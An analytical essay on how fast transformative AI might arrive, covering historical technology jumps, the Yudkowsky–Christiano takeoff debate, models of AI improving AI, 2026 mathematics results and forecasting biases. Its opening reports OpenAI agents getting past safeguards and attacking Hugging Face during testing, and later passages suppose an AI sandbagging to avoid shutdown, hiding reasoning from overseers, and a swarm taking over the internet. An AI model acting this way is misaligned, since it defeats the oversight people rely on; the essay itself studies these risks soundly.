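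California claims that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Research on catastrophe commonly uses "control" more strictly. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) reserves "loss of control" for cases in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) also notes that a strict definition leaves out cases in which people regain control easily. OpenAI did not detect unusual activity until three days after Hugging Face had disclosed the July attack. The attack is therefore evidence that agents can get past safeguards without their developer noticing at once, but not that people would be unable to regain control.

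The incidents were still the kind of small failure that optimists about gradual progress hope for. OpenAI called the July attack a "warning shot", according to TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*. Fortune's *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) says that researchers had predicted such incidents for years, but that others had often dismissed their predictions as hypothetical or alarmist.

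People disagreed about what the warning meant. TechRadar points out that some incidents happened because testers had left a route to the internet open while telling the models they were in a simulation. Someone could reasonably treat these cases as ordinary security mistakes. An article in Lawfare accepts that the July attack was real but argues that OpenAI used it to advertise how powerful its models are. Commercial pressure also continued. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Washington in the week after the company's disclosure, pushing for a quick release of its latest model.

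Some organisations changed their practices within months. OpenAI added ways to stop dangerous tasks and set up a round-the-clock response system, according to Inc. Russia. It also agreed to let four outside research groups examine its experimental models, training data and monitoring. But it kept the right to withhold some material, and one group, Apollo Research, may study only models and training periods agreed in advance. Reuters' *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026) describes how several American banks limited what their own agents could access and how long they could run.

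Governments moved more slowly. In September the heads of the largest AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that provides for internal and external safety auditors. By early December, Congress was considering several bills but had no clear consensus on what a final law should contain, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). One bill, introduced two days after OpenAI's disclosure, would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down AI systems. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill's definition of an incident excludes structured testing, where the July breach began.

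*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three main proposals for regulating the most advanced AI. The Act is the first to address the pace of development directly, and it would let a government body require companies to limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures, however, would take effect only after 18 months, which would mean June 2028 if Congress had passed it in December 2026. In September 2026, according to IBTimes UK, Amodei warned that a more capable swarm of agents could be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. If he is right, most of the rules would take effect at least nine months after such a swarm became possible. The main exception is that the Commerce Secretary would almost immediately gain the power to issue emergency orders halting development.

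## How to judge whether a jump is likely

The illustrative reader sees a 20% chance that transformative AI will arrive within three years and, if it does, a 25% chance that it will come through a capability jump. Together, these imply a 5% chance (20% × 25%) that a jump will bring transformative AI within three years. One way to test that figure is to count how often other technologies have jumped ahead of their earlier trends.

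### How often past technologies jumped

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) is a count of this kind. The researchers looked for inventions that might have caused a jump, chose something measurable about each one, such as the speed of a message across the Atlantic, and gathered historical data. They compared each new data point with the level the earlier rate of progress would have produced. For example, if a measure had been rising by 2 a year, stood at 600 five years ago and now stands at 800, the 200 units gained would have taken 100 years at the old rate. They took only five, so the progress came 95 years early. The researchers called a jump large if it was worth at least 100 years of earlier progress, and robust if the new point lay clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend.

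Of the 38 trends the researchers examined, 12 (32%) contained at least one large and robust jump, and ten events caused all of these jumps. The researchers deliberately picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps. As one of them explains in *a prior for technological discontinuities*, the 32% is the share of strong candidates that survived the final checks, so it is not a rate for technology in general.

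The forecast for AI depends on whether jumps are counted per year or per data point. On average, each trend had about 0.001 large and robust jumps a year, which gives a 0.3% chance over three years. But AI Impacts found that 1.4% of new data points were such jumps. If each leading AI system counts as a new data point, and developers release ten in three years, the chance of at least one jump is 1 − 0.986¹⁰, or about 13%, so the reader's 5% lies between the two forecasts.

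The yearly rate may be too low for AI, since some of the historical records cover thousands of years with few data points. The rate per data point is probably too high, since developers release AI systems so often that each one usually adds less than, say, a new record-breaking bridge. Both rates come from trends that the researchers expected to jump, so both may be too high. But a jump of only ten years would be alarming in AI, and including robust jumps of that size raises the count from 14 to 20. The reader's 5% is also a narrower claim than the ones the researchers counted, because the jump has to be big enough to deliver transformative AI. History alone therefore probably supports a figure below 5%, and a reader who keeps 5% needs a reason to think AI is different.

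### Why some technologies jumped

Katja Grace, who worked on the count, looks at the ten events one by one. The table lists six of them, with explanations based mainly on her *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020).

| Event | What improved | Years of earlier progress | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The steamship *Great Eastern* | Size of ships | About 400 | An engineer wanted to build a giant ship |
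| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | A method already in use on land crossed the ocean |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 | The German army wanted to frighten Parisians |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 | Aircraft finally had enough range |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 | Physicists had discovered a new source of energy |
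| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest working temperature | 140 | Chemists had found a new class of materials |

The transatlantic flight is the most instructive case. Aircraft had been getting faster for years, but none could cross the Atlantic until it could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane, in 1903, had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, which the fastest liners averaged by 1909. If it could have crossed the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. The first aircraft with the range, in 1919, crossed about four times as fast as the best liner. The record for crossing speed jumped because it reflected sixteen years of steady improvement in aircraft all at once.

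AI systems could produce a jump in the same way. Suppose their skill at a job improves every year, but they make too many mistakes for anyone to leave them unsupervised. Once the systems become reliable enough, employers could suddenly give them the whole job, and by then they would already be far better than people at most of it. As with the aircraft, someone who had followed skill and reliability separately could have predicted this. Grace similarly argues that people could have predicted the first intercontinental missiles' effect on the speed record from the trend in rocket speeds.

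Nuclear weapons gave much less warning. They used energy from a newly discovered process, needed a minimum amount of material to work, and attracted enormous spending almost as soon as scientists understood they were possible. The AI equivalent would be a new design principle that worked far better than present methods.

How large a jump looks depends on the trend it is measured against. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any ship before it, and Grace puts it some 400 years ahead of a steady trend. But the size of warships had been growing at an accelerating rate, along a curve so steep that extending it would give ships of unlimited size by the late 1860s. Measured against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. Similarly, when AI progress speeds up, a new system may be far above a straight line drawn through earlier results, yet close to a curve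 that was already bending upwards.

### Reasons AI might be different

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reviews the main reasons for expecting a jump as AI approaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), the ability to do any intellectual work people can do. It finds none of them convincing but treats the question as open.

One argument for a jump is that intelligence may depend on a single simple idea, so AI could remain weak until someone found the idea and then become powerful almost at once. AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things, and these have rarely produced large jumps. We would need evidence that intelligence is unusually simple, even among simple inventions, to expect a jump here.

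A trained AI system is also easy to copy, so the first human-level system might soon become millions. Copying can spread a jump quickly, but it doesn't cause one unless the new system is already much better than whatever it replaces. Other software is easy to copy too. When a company releases a better music player, people install it on millions of computers, but this isn't a jump, because most of those computers already have a player that is nearly as good.

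Another argument for a jump is that machines' skills are uneven. A machine can replace a person only once it is good enough at every part of the job, including the parts that are hardest for machines, and by then it will be far better than people at the rest. AI Impacts replies that people usually start using a machine alongside human workers well before it can replace them. This reply is weaker when the last missing skill is reliability, because a system that needs constant checking may save its user very little time.

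AI Impacts takes an intelligence explosion more seriously, although an explosion would not strictly be a jump. But it points out that feedback loops are common and very few come to dominate the world. It would find the argument strong if someone produced a model, based on measured relationships, in which the loop led to very fast growth.

In *Will AI see sudden progress?* (2018), Grace wrote that she did not yet find any of the arguments for a jump very compelling, but that many people who had thought about the subject disagreed, so she was probably missing something.

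### What Hanson, Yudkowsky and Christiano predicted

The best-known disagreement began in 2008, when Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the subject on a blog. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes what each expected. Hanson thought AI would transform the world as the Industrial Revolution did, through many inventions over decades, with no single turning point. Yudkowsky thought that once researchers built roughly human-like AI, it would become superintelligent within a few hours to a few years, depending on when one started counting. Hanson also expected the first such minds to be software copies of human brains. Machine learning has advanced much faster than brain copying, which makes his version of the gradual view less relevant today.

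Christiano defended a different version against Yudkowsky in 2021. He predicted that world output would double over a complete four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. World output now grows a little under 3% a year and doubles about every 25 years. Doubling in four years would require growth of about 19% a year. Christiano therefore expected several years of extraordinary growth as a warning before the most extreme change, though he gave the alternative about a one-in-three chance.

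His main reason was that anyone who can build a very useful machine could probably have built a slightly worse but still very useful one a little earlier. Yudkowsky replied that some inventions have no useful weaker version. The Wright brothers, for example, built the first aeroplane that flew at all, rather than enlarging one that already flew a little.

Yudkowsky also doubted that economic growth would give a warning even if the technology improved smoothly. Regulators might keep self-driving cars off the roads for years, but a dangerous AI could act without their approval. An AI could also pretend to be less capable than it was if it expected people to switch it off on learning the truth. These objections to relying on growth as a warning seem right whether or not a jump is likely. World output could stay on trend while AI systems became dangerous, so steady growth would be weak evidence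 of safety.

Much of the debate was about how humans came to differ so much from chimpanzees. The two lineages separated about seven million years ago, a short time compared with the roughly 500 million years in which animals have been evolving, yet humans can now build nuclear reactors. The same fraction of AI's history since 1955 would be about a year. Yudkowsky concluded from human evolution that a fairly small change in design can produce a huge range of abilities.

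Christiano answered that evolution selected chimpanzees for survival rather than for scientific ability, so it left easy improvements in reasoning unused until they happened to help with survival. AI companies, he argued, are trying to make their systems useful, so they would already have made any easy improvement. Yudkowsky partly accepted the difference but pointed out that evolution had not selected humans for building reactors either. Human minds were shaped by making hand axes and outwitting other people, yet they were general enough to build reactors.

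Christiano's answer is persuasive about abilities that developers measure and try to improve. It is less reassuring about other abilities, because he accepts that features nobody is working on can change quickly. For example, an AI system's ability to hide its reasoning from its overseers might improve suddenly as a side effect of training for something else. Someone could therefore expect AI's usefulness to rise smoothly and still expect surprises in the abilities that matter for safety.

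Yudkowsky also cited Bitcoin, nuclear weapons and AlphaGo, which suddenly outclassed earlier Go programs, while Christiano cited chess programs, computers and ships. The historical count supports Christiano on chess, where AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years in the best program's rating between 1984 and 2018. It supports him less on ships, because the *Great Eastern* was a jump. Trading examples can't settle the question, since each side can always find more.

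Yudkowsky's deeper argument, which does not depend on examples, is that past trends, such as the doubling of transistors on a chip every year and a half, show what researchers achieved while thinking at human speed. If minds that ran a million times faster did the research, there would be no reason to expect progress to keep to the same schedule. Christiano agreed that AI would accelerate its own development, but he expected AI that was mediocre at improving itself to come before AI that was great at it, so progress would accelerate over a period people could observe. How long that period lasts depends on how much each improvement in AI speeds up the next.

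### The arithmetic of AI improving AI

Let S be the quality of AI software, meaning how much useful work it gets from a given amount of computing power, and let E be all the research effort that anyone has ever put into improving it. A simple model assumes that

S is proportional to E^r

Each time the total effort doubles, software quality doubles r times. If r is 2, doubling the effort makes the software four times as good. If r is below 1, doubling the effort less than doubles the quality.

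To double S, researchers must multiply the total effort by 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore requires 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before, because the easier improvements come first. With a fixed number of human researchers, progress would slow down. But if AI does the research, software that is twice as good can do twice as much of it in the same time. The time for each doubling, compared with the one before, is then

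2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(−(1 − 1/r))

If r is greater than 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, so progress accelerates. If r is less than 1, each doubling takes longer.

| | r = 2 | r = 1 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second doubling | 8.5 months | 12 months | 14.3 months |
| Third doubling | 6 months | 12 months | 17 months |
| Ten doublings in total | 3.3 years | 10 years | 24.6 years |

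Ten doublings make the software about 1,000 times as good. When r is 2, the formula implies infinitely many doublings within 41 months. That can't happen, so some limit missing from the formula must take effect first.

If r were 0.8, software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion, but AI researchers would still speed up progress considerably. The second doubling would take about 14.3 months with AI researchers, compared with about 28.5 months with a fixed human workforce.

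AI could also provide far more researchers than people ever have, since training a system takes much more computing power than running it. A rough calculation quoted in Astral Codex Ten assumes that 20,000 good researchers now double the quality of AI software every two years, so each doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. If the work is 100 times harder by the time AI reaches human level, a doubling would take 4 million researcher-years. A developer with enough computing power to train such a system might then run 100 million copies on a tenth of that power. The copies could do the work in about two weeks if it were divided equally among them, and the calculation allows about a month.

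### How experiments and computing power could slow the loop

A hundred million researchers would not work 100 million times as fast as one, because some tasks have to happen in order and researchers duplicate each other's work. Suppose that doubling the number of AI researchers multiplies the speed of research by only 2^λ, where λ is between 0 and 1. Each doubling of software quality then takes 2^(1/r − λ) times as long as the one before. If λ is 0.5, twice as many researchers make only 41% more progress, and every doubling takes the same 12 months even if r is 2. Progress accelerates only if r × λ is greater than 1, so we cannot tell from an estimate of r alone whether to expect an explosion.

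AI researchers also need computers on which to test their ideas. Economists have a standard way to describe work that needs two ingredients. In its simplest form, with equal weight on each, it is

Research speed = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here L is the amount of research labour and K is the computing power available for experiments, both set to 1 at the start. The number ρ measures how easily one can replace the other. At ρ = 1, they are perfect substitutes. The further ρ falls below zero, the more a shortage of one slows the work, however much there is of the other.

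At ρ = −0.5, 100 times as much labour makes research only 3.3 times as fast if computing power stays the same. Even unlimited labour can't make it more than four times as fast. To go faster, AI researchers would have to find ways to learn more from each experiment, or people would have to build more chips, which takes factories and time. A long training run also takes months, no matter how clever the system that planned it.

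### Davidson's model

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, put these effects into a much larger model in January 2023. He set ρ to −0.5, based on the most similar cases in economics. His model also includes the money investors add as AI becomes more impressive. It ranks AI systems by "effective compute", the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in software.

He mainly asked how long AI would take to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by their economic value, to being able to do all of them. He estimated that this would require between ten and a billion times as much effective compute, with around 10,000 times most likely. His best guess was about three years, according to Astral Codex Ten. He then expected AI to go from human level to superintelligence in one to 12 months, because human-level AI would increase research on software more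 than tenfold, and software was already doubling in efficiency about once a year.

Davidson's model has 16 main inputs and about 50 others, all uncertain. He ran it many times with different values to see which mattered. Changing the inputs easily moved his date for human-level AI, around 2043 in the central case, but acceleration was harder to remove. It disappeared if extra researchers added almost nothing, if tasks that AI could not do held up nearly all the work, or if he set several inputs to cautious values together. Astral Codex Ten argued that the extreme values needed to prevent acceleration did not match ordinary economies, but acknowledged that an economy with 100 million researchers without bodies would be far from ordinary.

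Davidson's model goes some way towards the model that AI Impacts said would change its mind about feedback. But it does not support a jump, because it assumes that ability rises smoothly with effective compute and so could not produce one. It also does not address whether somebody will discover a new kind of AI that makes the existing trend irrelevant, as Yudkowsky expects. The illustrative reader could therefore accept everything in the model and leave the 25% chance of a jump unchanged. The model does show that a gradual transition could be over in less time than many governments need to pass a law and put it into effect.

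### The mathematics results of autumn 2026

The debates of 2008 and 2021 had to rely on analogies, but more direct evidence arrived in the autumn of 2026. According to BetaKit (2026), Christiano said in a November lecture that AI progress had accelerated over the past year, most visibly in mathematics. He argued that AI had helped produce more advances in October than mathematicians had made in the previous decade, and asked what would happen if the same occurred in machine learning.

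If he is right, one month contained at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate, which is about the smallest jump AI Impacts would count. But he is judging the importance of many different results, and without a record of progress on a single scale, nobody can say whether the jump would qualify as robust.

Some of the results are also less secure than others. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the most famous one, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with an unreleased version of the company's AI model, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the pattern of the prime numbers. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains that, when Alpöge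 released the proof, reviewers still had to check that the code proved the right statement and contained no unfinished steps or extra assumptions.

Within a day, the groups that maintain Lean and its main mathematical library certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). Experts had already vetted the library's statement of the hypothesis, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Several independently written programs then checked the proof, including two that have been formally proved never to accept a false proof.

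Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published a log of the checks, which also cover a more general version of the hypothesis for functions called Dirichlet L-functions. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), the log shows that the main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms. The verified result does not cover every broader form of the hypothesis.

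Verification by computer is different from acceptance by mathematicians. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, will consider an award only after the solution has been published, at least two years have passed and mathematicians generally accept it. The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* reports that in early December the institute had not decided whether an AI-assisted proof could win. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard said that no human yet fully understood the proof, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). These facts give little reason to doubt that the proof is correct.

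In September, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved a version of the problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. In this version, an outside force acts on the fluid. Globes' *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?*, citing the BBC, reports that researchers have less confidence in this proof than in the Riemann proof. Some also claim that OpenAI relied on others' earlier work more than it had acknowledged.

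Even the verified proof is ambiguous evidence of a jump. An open problem is either solved or unsolved, so a steady rise in ability could produce no solutions for years and then a burst of them, much as steady progress in chess led to the sudden defeat of human players. Higher spending may also explain part of the burst. Globes cites estimates that AI companies are spending tens of millions of dollars on computing power to work on such problems, and the *Great Eastern* shows that one expensive project can depart far from a trend.

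People still played a part. Alpöge started from a method that Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 to prove a similar statement in a simpler area of mathematics, and he found a replacement for a step that does not work with whole numbers. Claude then worked out how to complete the argument and, in Alpöge's words, "far outpaced me". This is strong evidence that AI can make advances that the best mathematicians have tried and failed to make, but weaker evidence that it can choose and direct a research programme alone.

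Christiano thinks machine learning is similar enough to mathematics to see comparable gains, and companies have much more reason to invest in it. But he also describes it as messier and more limited by computing power, according to BetaKit. In mathematics, an AI system can write a proof and have Lean check it without running any experiments. A new way of training AI may work very well on a small system but fail on a large one, and researchers can find out only by paying to train the large one. In terms of the formula for research speed, an advance in machine learning may need a lot of K, whereas a proof needs little.

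A fairer test of whether ability jumped would give older and newer systems the same unsolved problems and the same computing budget. If the number of solutions then rose sharply from one system to the next, extra spending could not explain the rise. The problems would also need to vary widely in difficulty, to distinguish a jump from steady improvement that crossed a threshold. After a jump, the new system would solve problems far harder than its predecessor could, rather than only slightly harder ones.

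## Whether people underestimate transformative change, and how to correct for it

The illustrative reader's 20% chance that transformative AI arrives within three years is a guess about the speed of change. People who expect it to arrive early often say such guesses are too low, because humans can't picture rapid growth and have scoffed at many inventions that later changed the world. If they are right, the reader should raise the 20%, and perhaps the conditional risks too.

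### How people misjudge growth

In 1975 the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria gave people a series of numbers in which each year's figure was about 2.7 times the one before, and asked for the figure in the tenth year. Continuing the pattern gives about 22,000, but nine out of ten participants answered with less than half that.

Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, describe such answers with a formula. If x counts the steps and the true series is

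y = e^(bx)

then each step multiplies it by e^b. People continue the series as if each step multiplied it by α × e^(βb), where α is 1 or slightly more and β is usually below 0.2. Suppose something doubles at every step. With α at 1 and β at 0.2, people would expect it to grow by only 15% a step. After five steps it would be 32 times its original size, and they would expect it to have merely doubled.

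Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate growth that compounds, often by picturing it as a straight line. It can cost people money. Household surveys in the 1970s and 1980s asked how much people would repay on a $1,000 purchase over 12 monthly instalments, and what interest rate this implied. Someone who expected to repay $1,200 might have answered 20%. The true annual rate is about 35%, because the buyer owes the full $1,000 only until the first instalment. *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (Stango and Zinman, 2009) found that more biased households borrowed more and saved less than otherwise similar households.

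*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three studies of the bias, run in March 2020, when American Covid-19 cases were doubling every three days. In the first, participants guessed the number of cases on each of the past five days. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and so underestimated the growth by 45.7%. In another study, participants learned the current number of cases and the doubling time, then estimated the number 15 days ahead. Half of them first made four intermediate estimates, three days apart, and their final figures were 173% higher than those of the half who answered at once. Both groups had the same facts, so the difference came from working through the doublings.

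The way a trend is presented also affects how much people underestimate it. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, 122 people extended epidemic curves, and they underestimated the growth most when the chart had an ordinary scale. The error was much smaller on a logarithmic scale, where steady percentage growth appears as a straight line. Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, found that people also do considerably better with a shrinking series. Someone following AI might therefore judge the trend better by watching the price of a fixed task fall than by watching ability rise. Few people seek such help, perhaps because they don't think they need it. Levy and Tasoff (2017), in *Exponential-growth bias and overconfidence*, found that people overestimate how well they can answer questions about exponential growth, even with a spreadsheet.

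These findings concern unaided guesses, so someone who has already calculated an arrival date from a measured doubling time has dealt with the bias, and making the date even earlier would correct for it twice. The right answer in the 1975 experiment also assumed continued growth, so participants who sensibly expected the series to level off, as epidemics do, were counted as biased. Experiments on how people extend a series of numbers can't establish whether AI progress will level off.

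Another supposed error is normalcy bias, the expectation that life will go on much as before even after a warning. How serious this is depends on how often life does go on as before. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on a 2022 tournament in which the institute asked 169 experts and superforecasters about threats to humanity. Of the 172 questions, 38 now have answers. On those, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that nothing would change and one that current trends would continue. The first was hard to beat partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. The two rules give almost the same answer for a slow trend but can give very different answers for a fast one, and AI is the area where expecting little change has recently done worst.

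### Forecasts of AI that proved too slow

In August 2021, computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt's research group offered prizes for forecasts of AI test scores over the next four years. One of the tests was MATH, a set of mathematics problems on which the best system then scored 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by the end of June 2022 and 52% by June 2025. The best score in June 2022 was 50.3%, so progress they had expected to take almost four years took about ten months. Steinhardt had thought their forecasts were surprisingly high.

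The size of the miss was partly luck, since the 50.3% result came out on the day the forecast fell due. But scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, also beat the forecast, at 67.5% against 57.1%, and both results fell outside the range that the forecasters had given a 90% chance. Video recognition came in slightly above the forecast. The only score below the forecast, 66.6% against 70.4%, was on a test of whether image recognition still works when someone deliberately alters the pictures. This test is the closest of the four to a measure of safety, so the result gives a little support to the worry that reliability improves more slowly than ability, though one small shortfall is weak evidence.

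The participants in the 2022 tournament did no better. AI systems performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a probability of 2.3% and experts 8.6%. Across this and three other measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what actually happened, and experts 24.6%.

The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a standing panel of experts and superforecasters, which has made similar errors. In its late-2025 survey, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected AI to solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. An OpenAI model reached 33% soon after the survey closed. But the set contained only 15 problems, as a reader of the survey pointed out, so solving a few of them could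 look like five years of progress in a few weeks. The new model had solved five, and earlier models had already solved three between them.

The panel's next miss involved a larger set of problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey from April and May 2026 about the length of software tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time, measured by the hours a human expert would need. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours.

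### Forecasts that proved too fast

The record of overestimating change goes back further. In 1965, Good predicted that an ultraintelligent machine would be built in the twentieth century. That same year Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

A sceptical post, *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble popping* (2025), collects more recent cases. Elon Musk had by then predicted about seven times, roughly once a year since 2018, that Tesla's cars would drive themselves within a year or so. In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code by September. In September he said this was true at Anthropic and several other companies, and then, when pressed, that it was true "on many teams, not uniformly". During 2025 the forecast for the arrival of AGI on the forecasting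 site Metaculus moved from 2030 to 2033. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and capabilities then surge. According to the post, its date was really 2028 even at publication and had since slipped to 2029.

These cases are not equally damaging. If each of Musk's predictions had had even a 50% chance of coming true, the probability of seven misses in a row would have been below 1%, so his method was clearly at fault. But a forecaster can move a date later without having made a mistake. If an event has the same small chance of happening every year, the median date moves one year later with each year that passes without it. A slip of one year in *AI 2027*'s date is therefore weak evidence of anything. Metaculus's date slipped by three years in one year, which suggests that its forecasters had learned something or had been too confident before. The post extrapolates that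 slippage to put AGI in 2057, then calls the calculation ridiculous.

Predictions of catastrophe also have a poor record. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich warned that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, and nothing on that scale happened. The sceptical post suggests that 0.00% of predictions of the end of the world have come true. For predictions of extinction, the figure could hardly be anything else, since nobody would be around to record a success. It is still a fair warning about the people who make such predictions and about how persuasive a bad argument can be. Lesser disasters leave survivors who can record them, so the record of predictions about those is a better guide.

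Another difficulty is that people can be too lenient when they grade their own predictions. The post accuses the futurist Ray Kurzweil of finding ways to declare his failed predictions essentially correct. By contrast, one writer in *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of forecasts that had come due, marked his own prediction false because he had underestimated language models. The collection also includes a prediction that a model as good as OpenAI's o3 would run on fairly modest hardware by the third quarter of 2025. A comparable model appeared in the fourth quarter.

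Asking many people the same questions in advance gives a fairer picture. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses the answers of 421 people. Half of them expected AI to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning research problems (1 = human experts) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
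| Very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| Repairs to real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| Hacking competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

People who already expected rapid progress predicted the test scores roughly correctly, although those who expected it soonest did no better than the rest. The group as a whole underestimated revenue by almost half, partly because the starting figure was out of date. But revenue also grew about 4.8-fold in a year, when many of them had expected it to double or triple. They also greatly overestimated how much the public would worry.

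### What the record can and cannot support

The dismissal of AI risk is evidence that the risk is real only if true claims are dismissed more often than false ones. The familiar examples of experts who dismissed aeroplanes or the internet don't establish this, because people selectively remember the dismissed claims that came true.

Suppose that of 1,000 claims that some invention will soon transform the world, 50 are true. Experts dismiss 40 of the 50 true claims and 855 of the 950 false ones. A historian who collects embarrassing dismissals will find 40. But only 4.5% of the 895 dismissed claims are true, slightly below the 5% among claims in general. The experts in this example miss most of the true claims, yet their dismissal still counts very slightly against a claim. If they dismissed true and false claims at the same rate, their dismissal would be uninformative, and readers could ignore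 it but could not count it in a claim's favour.

The AI forecasts are better evidence than the famous anecdotes because people wrote them down before the results came in. Forecasts of test scores tended to be too low, but this tendency doesn't extend to technology in general. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was.

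A high test score does not necessarily mean a large effect on the world. Epoch AI points out that the machine learning problems in its table are tidy and give quick feedback, whereas real AI research involves enormous bodies of code and many tasks at once. A system can therefore match human experts on the test without being able to automate their jobs. This explains how forecasts could underestimate progress on tests in the same years that forecasts overestimated progress on self-driving cars. Customers paid far more for AI than even enthusiasts predicted, which is some evidence against expecting only modest effects. But people will pay for a useful tool, and that tool may still be far from doing most of the work that now requires people.

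Underestimating the speed of AI progress is even weaker evidence of underestimating its danger. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on questions settled by 2025 and their estimates of long-term risk. So neither the sceptics' poor record on the olympiad nor the failure of Musk's timetable shows whether the sceptics are right about extinction.

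### Correcting an estimate

Whether an arrival date needs correcting for exponential growth bias depends on where the date came from. If it came from a general feeling about how fast AI is moving, the best remedy is to write down the growth rate and work forward in short steps, which worked for Lammers and colleagues' participants. If it came from a calculation of that kind, the bias gives no reason to change it.

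The next step is to find out how far forecasts of the same kind have missed, and in which direction. A general correction for human short-sightedness would be a mistake, because no such general error shows up in the data. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports on an analysis of about a million settled questions from four forecasting platforms. The analysis found that collective forecasts mostly matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

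A forecast's error can usefully be stated as the ratio of the actual time to the forecast time. The progress on MATH took less than a quarter of the time forecast. By 2025, Musk's self-driving cars had taken at least seven times as long as forecast. Nobody knows the ratio for transformative AI, because it has not arrived, so the reader has to spread credence over several possible ratios. AI could hardly transform the economy without being able to do well on tests, so test scores deserve some of the weight, but not all of it.

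Suppose the reader initially gave transformative AI a 6% chance of arriving within two years, 10% within three, 24% within six and 40% within twelve. If everything takes half the time forecast, the chance of arrival within three years rises from 10% to 24%, the figure the reader had given for six years. The same method works for other errors. If everything takes a quarter of the time forecast, the three-year chance is 40%, and if everything takes one and a half times as long as forecast, it is 6%.

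| Time actually needed, compared with the forecast | Uncorrected forecast to read off | Chance of arrival within three years |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter | Within 12 years | 40% |
| Half | Within 6 years | 24% |
| The same | Within 3 years | 10% |
| Half as long again | Within 2 years | 6% |

If the reader considers the four errors equally likely, the corrected chance is the average across them, 20%, which is the figure in the reader's original table. The range also widens. The chance of arrival reached 24% after six years before the correction, and now reaches it after anywhere from 18 months to nine years, depending on the error. The result also depends heavily on the first row. A reader who removed that row because they thought test scores were irrelevant would get about 13%.

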